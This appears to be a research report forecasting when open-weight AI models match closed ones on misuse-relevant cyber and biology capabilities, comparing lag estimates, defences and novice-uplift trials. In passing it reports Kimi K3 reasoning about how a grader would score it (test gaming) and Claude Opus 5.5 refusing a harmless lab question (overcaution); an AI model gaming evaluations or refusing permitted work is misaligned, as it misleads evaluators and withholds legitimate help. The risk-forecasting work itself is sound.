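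This is a large part of why Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework sets a lower threshold score for open-weight models than for closed ones. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The claim is more persuasive because it makes Z.ai's own releases harder to justify.

Their other reason is that a single release reaches every kind of user at once. They distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams able to retrain a model fully; and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. They partly agree with Lambert about the largest models, which take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

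Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the score should be. They also recommend lighter measures for releases well below the closed frontier, but a model that far behind may already have crossed a fixed threshold.

How much capability further training adds depends partly on what the developer left out of the original training data. Tse and colleagues report that models that never saw the hazardous material resist retraining far more strongly than models that saw it and were made safe afterwards, although a user can still supply the missing information while using the model. A forecaster should therefore assume that elicitation will add less capability when a developer has filtered its data well.

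### When defenders raise the threshold

An attacker with a capable model and the means to run it still has to get past whatever defences exist by then. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argued that governments should concentrate on improving those defences. She thinks trying to keep a fixed level of capability away from bad actors indefinitely will fail, because the cost of reaching it drops so fast. A capability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is under suspicion.

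Her alternative is to make the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, which is much the same as the preparation time UK AISI describes. Defenders could use it to help critical infrastructure operators rework their security, for example, or to expand DNA order screening and stockpile protective equipment. For a given attacker, the buffer lasts for the lag plus the access delay, so if Lambert's argument is correct, defenders have longer than the lag alone.

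Developers can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, and evaluators can lengthen it by spotting the capability sooner. Z.ai briefly delayed the spread of GLM-5.3 by giving selected security partners about two weeks with the model before full access, according to traeai. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

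Some people argue that defenders using the newest model can hold off attackers using an older one. Toner expects this to work to some extent, in some cases. She worries that the defenders' lead could be too short or the repairs too hard, and that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that last case, a model would cross a harm threshold without any new release.

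Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. In the earlier invented case, AI raised expected damage from cyberattacks to $72 million a year, above a regulator's limit of $60 million. If better backups halve the damage from each successful attack, the total falls to $36 million, back under the limit, and it would take a more capable model to exceed it.

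*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities it had found using an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. Yet about five months after the April release, GLM-5.3 began a series of successful attacks on Firefox.

The repairs were part of the problem, because a published fix points attackers to a flaw that remains in browsers users haven't updated. But the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and similar attacks should now be harder. Firefox and Chrome have also moved to weekly updates. The head start very likely made Firefox safer, but Firefox was still vulnerable to attacks using the next good open-weight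 model.

In a forecast, it matters whether defences improve once or keep improving. If defenders raise the threshold by d points a month while open-weight models gain g, then

open-weight crossing date = t₀ + (h − s₀) / (g − d)

In the earlier invented example, open-weight models were 12 points short in month 12 and gained 2 points a month, so the trend reached the threshold in month 18. If defenders raise the threshold by half a point a month from month 12 on, the crossing moves to month 20. If they raise it by 2 points a month, the models never reach it. A single clean-up that raises the threshold by 6 points delays the crossing by only three months.

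### Three separate adjustments

Access, elicitation and defence each change a different part of the forecast.

| Adjustment | What it changes | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Access (A) | months before the actor can afford the model and has a working harness | later, or none |
| Elicitation (E) | points the actor can add to the published score | earlier |
| Defence (D) | points by which the threshold has risen | usually later |

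For a one-off improvement in defences,

crossing date for an actor = t₀ + (h + D − s₀ − E) / g + A

Suppose that in the same example skilled elicitation adds 4 points and a clean-up raises the threshold by 6. Elicitation alone would move the crossing from month 18 to month 16, and the clean-up alone would delay it to month 21. With both, the crossing comes in month 19. If Lambert's price is right, that date applies to an actor who can pay $10,000 a day. If prices fall tenfold a year, an actor who can pay $1,000 a day waits another 12 months, until month 31.

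A forecaster who ignored both elicitation and defence would have predicted month 18 and been nearly right for the richer actor, but only because the two errors happened to cancel, which they won't do for every actor. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure, money and time mostly determine A, while technical sophistication and organisation matter more for E. Prior knowledge changes h, since an expert needs the model for fewer steps.

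Forecasters can also easily count elicitation twice. If they have already lowered the threshold for open-weight models because users can retrain them, as Tse and colleagues propose, adding E to the score repeats the correction. Forecasters using the lag method need a correction only if testers elicited open-weight models less fully than closed ones, which would make the measured lag too long.

D is the hardest of the three to measure. Evaluators can retrain a model to see how far its score rises, and they can look up what computing costs. Mozilla's 271 fixes made Firefox harder to attack, but no benchmark measures that improvement in points.

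## How long the lag is, and how far the benchmark changes it

Published estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from what the testers measured and how they counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another.

### General capability

Epoch AI has measured the lag on its capability index twice. In October 2025, it plotted the best open-weight scores and the best scores overall over time, and measured how much later the open-weight line reached each score. From January 2023 onwards, the lag averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), and the gap in scores averaged 7 points. The lag varied widely. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of its day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level with the best until OpenAI released o1-mini, but DeepSeek-V2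 took about 14 months to match GPT-4.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated four months and 8 points, but it covered a different period and used a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the number of days between the two dates. The rise from 3.5 months to four is therefore poor evidence that the lag grew. Epoch AI thinks four months may be too low, partly because closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

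*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figure, which is shorter. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. For each major open-weight release, he measured the lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the weights became public. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model as of December.

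Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release day and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model came out in the 29 days between. Both numbers are correct, but the release-day figure is usually too short for a forecaster who wants the lag at a fixed threshold.

Suppose closed models improve steadily, and a new open-weight leader appears every four months, three months behind closed models at release. If the harm threshold equals the new model's score, the lag is three months. If the threshold is just above the previous open-weight leader's score, closed models passed it nearly seven months before the new release. There is no reason to expect harm thresholds to line up with release scores, so the typical lag is about five months.

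Epoch AI's day-by-day average includes this extra waiting time. Raschka's release-day figures leave it out, and so do the lags that UK AISI and CAISI report, which compare the release dates of two models.

### What counts as a match

Epoch AI's two figures for early 2026, 8 points and four months, are hard to reconcile at first sight. On the October 2025 version of the index, the frontier rose from 140.6 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap corresponds to

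8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Because index scores carry statistical error, Epoch AI uses a procedure called bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from all the benchmark scores, in which some scores appear several times and others not at all, refits the index to that sample, and repeats this many times. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits, even if the closed model scores higher in all the others.

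Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up by score alone, but it may well have under the 5% rule, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap for most of their width.

The 8-point gap is the difference between the best scores on each day, so it includes no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six, which is close to 6.4.

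The pace of progress explains some of what remains, because 15 points a year is only an average. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released 8.5 months apart. The frontier has moved much faster recently. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's in April. If refitting has not shifted the scale much, closed models gained 8 points in less than four months at that rate. An 8-point gap can therefore mean a lag of anywhere from under four months to over eight, depending on when closed models covered that part of the scale.

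The strict rule is better for a central forecast. The 5% rule tests whether the data can exclude a tie, so noisier data produce more ties and a shorter measured lag, even if the models are the same. The 5% rule is more useful for setting the early end of a range.

Testers also measure the lag from different dates. CAISI and UK AISI count from the release of the closed model that the open-weight one resembles. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which closed models were no better than the open-weight one. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro beat it by 3.5 points on 18 November. An open-weight model released in late April 2026 that tied with GPT-5 would be 8.5 months behind, counting from GPT-5's release. Epoch AI's method would give about five months if no closed model released between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro was significantly better than GPT-5. This example is very close to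 DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI judged similar to GPT-5 and therefore eight months behind.

### Cyber capability

UK AISI's July 2026 estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag combines two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

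The upper figure comes from the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

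UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well on them as Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June 2026. Kimi's weights were released in November, between four and five months later, and UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Neither model completed the hardest network, so the lag for attacks that difficult is still unknown.

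Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, since *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares "today's best open-weight model" with closed models of 6 to 7 months before. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and the lag counted from then would be about 4 to 5 months, which agrees well with UK AISI's estimate.

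### Public and private tests

In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, based mostly on data collected by Epoch AI, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The analysts set threshold scores on each benchmark, usually at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. If the same pair of models was first at several thresholds on one benchmark, they counted only one of those measurements. This gave about 110 measurements from nine public and eight private benchmarks.

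A single strong open-weight release can close several lags of different lengths at once. Suppose closed models pass 30%, 35% and 40% in months 0, 2 and 5, and the best open-weight score jumps from 28% to 41% in month 10. The lags at those thresholds are 10, 8 and 5 months, an average of 7.7. Counting only the highest threshold the new model passed gives 5. In one measurement, Kimi K2.5 ended a ten-month gap, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier overall. For a harm threshold, the longer figure can be the right one, because the threshold may lie anywhere between the old and new open-weight scores.

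The analysts listed several weaknesses in their own data:

- **Missing models.** Few benchmarks have tested every important model. When an untested model would probably have passed a threshold first and changed the lag significantly, the analysts discarded the measurement. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the analysts overruled it several times, always to let a measurement in.
- **Faulty hosting.** Errors by the outside hosts that run open-weight models may have lengthened the lag, mainly on private tests.
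- **Luck.** Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.
- **Leaks.** Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles have passed through closed developers' systems. Both would raise closed models' scores, which could make 8 to 10 months too long.

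Several of the public benchmarks rely on developers' self-reported scores. The two sets of benchmarks do not overlap, yet the lag changed similarly over time on both, which makes it less likely that either trend is an accident.

Faulty hosting can't fully explain why the lag is longer on private tests. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented servers and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science test. V4 Pro still did much worse than closed models on the two tests that CAISI considers uncontaminated. It scored 46% against Opus 4.6's 63% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

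A more likely explanation is that open-weight developers train more aggressively towards public benchmarks, or do not fully remove test questions from their training data. Epoch AI also finds the first plausible. The 17-benchmark comparison suggests that private tests may have a milder version of this problem, because developers tend to train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks. It speculates that the lag is even longer on real work. If so, the lag is also longer for attackers' work, and even forecasts based on private tests would put the crossing date too early.

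### One model, several lags

Comparing one model's results across tests shows how much the choice of test matters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
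| | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | UK AISI, 32-step attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| | CAISI, overall index | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Z.ai's own claim about coding | between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| | CAISI, cyber index | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
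| | CAISI, overall index | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| | UK AISI, 32-step attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Moonshot AI, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | just below Opus 5.5 | close to none |
| | Raschka, general index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months |
| | UK AISI, new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

For all three models, the developer's own figures give the shortest lag. This can happen even if every score is accurate. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing V4 Pro's results. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was level with models including Opus 4.6, but on CAISI's scale it scored 199 points below Opus 4.6. That gap means Opus 4.6 should have about a 76% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

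Without the developers' own figures, estimates of the lag still range from five to eight months for V4 Pro and from four to almost seven for GLM-5.2. If a closed model crossed a harm threshold at the start of June 2026, a trailing model would cross it in November with a five-month lag, or in February 2027 with an eight-month lag.

### Why independent tests disagree

**Some tests are too easy.** A model 200 points ahead of another on CAISI's scale solves about 76% of a test's tasks if the weaker model solves half, and 99% if the weaker model solves 97%. One of CAISI's mathematics sets has only 30 problems, so a gap of two percentage points is less than one problem, and chance can easily reverse it.

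CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar reversal. On problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, but on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. A forecaster who used only the mathematics problems would conclude that there was no lag.

**Long tasks magnify small differences.** Suppose one model succeeds at a single step 98% of the time and another 96%. A test of separate steps would show them as nearly equal. If an attack needs 32 such steps in a row without retries, the first model completes it 52% of the time and the second 27%. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's narrow tasks but almost seven months behind on the simulated attack. In that attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

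UK AISI cannot tell whether such stalls come from a missing security skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan. A skilled attacker supervising the model can take over the planning or supply the missing step, and in that case the four-month figure is more relevant.

**Each index has its own mix of tasks.** In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets and on FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning. It lost by one point on another science test, and by more on every test of cyber, software engineering and abstract reasoning. An index of only mathematics and science would have put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6, which is less than three months older, while an index without those subjects would have put it clearly behind.

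CAISI gives each subject area equal weight, which is reasonable for an overall measure, but the weights don't reflect what an attack needs. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it also added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw, and dropped the abstract puzzles it had used for V4 Pro. V4 Pro's eight-month lag and GLM-5.2's six-month lag are therefore not strictly comparable.

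The lag can be different for unusual skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested models on photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on this test, compared with four months on the general index that May.

### GLM-5.3 and CyberGym

A developer's headline result and an independent index can both be accurate yet appear to contradict each other. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in code, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, which was about two months old. That result suggests the lag had almost vanished, but Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind in October.

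GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym was under one percentage point. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 on other cyber evaluations. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a model from April, but it used its own version of the test, so the two scores may not be fully comparable.

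These results suggest that GLM-5.3 was level with a closed model from June at finding flaws, and slightly behind one from April at exploiting them. Epoch AI's index, counted back from October, places it level with the best closed models of mid-March to mid-April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes training that rewarded the model for finding flaws, which may explain why it compares better with closed models at finding them than at exploiting them.

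The relevant result depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who can write exploits but lacks undiscovered flaws would benefit from GLM-5.3, which had caught up at finding them. For an attacker who needs help with both, the date to forecast is when a trailing model becomes capable enough at the skill it is weaker in.

### Choosing a measure for a misuse

A forecaster should first identify what the attacker needs the model to do, then use the measurement closest to that, relying on a general index only if nothing more specific is available.

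| What the attacker needs | Closest measurement | Lag when the open-weight model came out |
|---|---|---|
| help with single technical steps | UK AISI's narrow tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| flaws found in source code | CyberGym, as reported by Z.ai | about 2 months or less |
| a whole network attack with no human help | UK AISI's simulated networks | 4 to more than 7 months |
| a novice guided through laboratory work | none of these | unknown |

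The single-step lag is the best supported of these, because UK AISI tested 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty and CAISI's separate cyber index also gave a four-month lag for GLM-5.2. The CyberGym figure is the least reliable, because it is the developer's own and comes from a single test. All of these lags are measured on release day, so a forecaster should add time for the wait between open-weight releases.

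It might seem that a general index could stand in for a specific one after a fixed correction. The evidence is against this, because the correction does not even have a consistent sign. On CAISI's scales, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. On Epoch AI's, open-weight models were four months behind overall in the spring and 6 to 7 months behind in cyber in the autumn. (Some of that second difference comes from the rules for counting, but it still points the opposite way.)

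Individual models vary even more. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure, but it scored 32.2% in the joint UK and US government assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Developers can also raise or lower a dangerous skill while general scores keep rising. Z.ai's training raised GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws. Moonshot AI, by contrast, removed hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. That may help explain why the model was two months behind in general but four to five months behind on UK AISI's networks, though it still matched Mythos 5 there. Forecasters could not have predicted either decision from a general index.

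For biology, the available lags are much less informative. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. CAISI's science tests include biology, and V4 Pro scored slightly higher on FrontierScience than Opus 4.6, which is less than three months older. Those tests consist of hard questions with short answers. The results support a short lag for scientific knowledge, but a novice trying to make a pathogen also has to carry out physical procedures and work out why they fail. A model can answer such questions well without being much help with those tasks.

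## What human trials say about the threshold in biology

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, directly tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work by putting them in a laboratory, giving half of them the models, and counting how many succeeded. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that, on the main measure, people with the best AI models of the time did no better than people with only the internet.

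### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial had 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All took a four-hour course in using language models. Then 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals but no instructions, so each had to find a protocol, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

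The models were all closed and came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. None ran with safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests.

The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot replicate. The main measure was whether a person finished all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

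| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells. It narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and at 21 of them more people succeeded with models than without.

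Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but the groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Too few successes to settle it

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models, but far fewer did. Experts and experienced forecasters also predicted much higher completion rates than the trial found.

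Low completion rates reduce a trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose models double the odds of finishing. A starting rate of 6.6% would rise to about 12.3%, or nine or ten people out of 77 instead of five, and chance alone can easily hide a difference that small. Hong and colleagues put the power to detect a doubling at about 36%, so the trial would miss a real doubling almost two times in three. The power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would mean about 13 people finishing, was 73%.

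The observed result was just as fragile. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have come out ahead.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in skill between participants and in difficulty between tasks. Including the easier tasks gave them far more successes to compare, because dozens of people succeeded at those. They estimated that AI models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. For the core tasks alone, the estimate was 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35).

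The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It also treats success at growing cells as evidence about tasks where models may help less. Still, under both analyses, a moderate benefit remains possible and a very large one is unlikely.

### A fourfold gain on the computer

Another study from February 2026 seemed to find the opposite. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

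Two small groups took part. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. That comparison may flatter the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The multiple also sounds more impressive than the accuracy behind it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, gives the rates as 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models were still wrong about five times in six. (The ratio of those rates is 3.4, so 4.16 is not a simple division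 of one by the other.)

The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found a more extreme version of this in medical advice. Models alone identified the right conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. A forecast based on what models can do alone will therefore tend to give too early a date for novices. The gap could narrow without a new release, though, as people get better at using models.

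### Why both results can be right

The two studies used many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference cannot be due to the models. The intervals almost touch, at 2.62 and 2.63, but they measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

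This is partly because a novice with only the internet had 156 hours in the laboratory and could keep trying until something worked, so getting the right information sooner helped less than it would on a timed problem. There was also less room for improvement on some tasks. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so models could have raised that rate 1.8-fold at most, while an accuracy of 5% can rise twentyfold. That limit does not explain the result for the whole workflow, which only 6.6% of the internet group finished.

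The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a thing or watching someone do it. A model can describe healthy cells, but a video shows what they look like. On this view, better models would not help novices much until the models could teach manual skills.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) weakens that explanation by re-examining the participants' notebooks and chats from the DNA task. In the first step of that task, which can be done entirely at a computer, people choose which pieces to use and which method to join them with. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle.

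But many people had requested several pieces, and only some of the pieces were right. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group with models against 18% of the group without. The 32% figure is probably too high, because people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at the bench. Even so, correct advice on one computer-based step might have turned the only task where models did not help into one where they nearly doubled the success rate. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 who chose correctly failed.

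Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. They expect new trials could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on laboratory inexperience for security at all, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The 1.42-fold estimate describes mid-2025 models, and there is good reason to doubt that it holds for later ones.

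### Carrying the trial over to open-weight models

Hong and colleagues tested no open-weight models, but a forecaster can still use their result:

1. Take a biology test on which the trial's models have scores, and note the best of them.
2. Find the first open-weight model that scored as high.
3. From its release date, assume that open-weight models give novices the uplift the trial measured, with the trial's full interval.

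The obvious test for the first step is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

For the second step, the best scale is probably the Bio Capabilities Index from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the VCT. The index combines many biology tests using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. SecureBio's announcement of it gives no scores for open-weight models, so the date of the match has to come from other evidence:

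- **August 2025.** OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss came close to one of the company's closed models on one biology test.
- **Early 2026.** Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested models on three tasks that combine biology and programming. Every model beat the median expert on all three, including the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.
- **July 2026.** Kimi K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, on nearly all the biology tests in LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*. That is a lag of between five and six months.

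SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a lag of around four months but doesn't specify which capabilities it covers. A lag of four to eight months would mean that open-weight models matched o3 and Claude Opus 4 between August 2025 and January 2026. They took longer to match GPT-5, whose open-weight equivalent on CAISI's general index was DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

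The third step is simple arithmetic. Without models, 6.6% of novices finished the core tasks. Multiplying by 1.42 gives about 9% with an open-weight model of mid-2025 quality, and the ends of the interval give 5% and 17%. (This uses the estimate for a typical task. The one for the core tasks gives nearly the same answer, 9%, with a range of 5% to 16%.)

The trial's models had no safety classifiers, so they resemble open-weight models more than they resemble the products their developers sell. In SecureBio's tests, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous topics. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a harmless question about preparing clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and an expert scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek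 V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question and one grader, so it can't establish a lag.

Refusals can also make open-weight models appear to catch up too early. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than half of the questions on one SecureBio test and over 90% on another, though SecureBio found that it did very well on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers therefore makes open-weight models appear to have overtaken Opus 4 before they did.

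LatchBio noticed that Kimi K3 kept reasoning about how a grader would mark its work, even when there was no grader. If a model has learned to satisfy graders, its scores may overstate how much it would help a real person.

The trial's interval also goes out of date as open-weight models improve. It applies to open-weight models about as good as the closed models of mid-2025, and probably not to ones that no longer make the mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues found. If Kimi K3 is as good at biology as a closed model from February 2026, the interval may have applied to the best open-weight models for less than a year.

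### A trial can take as long as the lag

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results on how much the tested models helped came out almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. Open-weight models lag behind the leading models by roughly the same amount of time, so they had probably caught up with most of the tested models by then.

One of the trial's researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four frontier models came out while the trial was running, and proposed running a new trial about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, and adding another model to an existing trial is cheap. The main obstacle is finding people who can run a trial. Four people worked on this one for more than a year.

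If each trial took two months and its analysis took one more, a closed model released just before a trial would have a result after three months. A closed model released just after the trial started would have to wait for the next one and would have a result after nine months. An open-weight model could match the closed model before then.

The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem, so it does not work for releases that nobody can roll back, as the post acknowledges. An open-weight developer would need trial results before release, and the quickest source may be a trial already run on a closed model with similar scores.

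### From uplift to expected deaths

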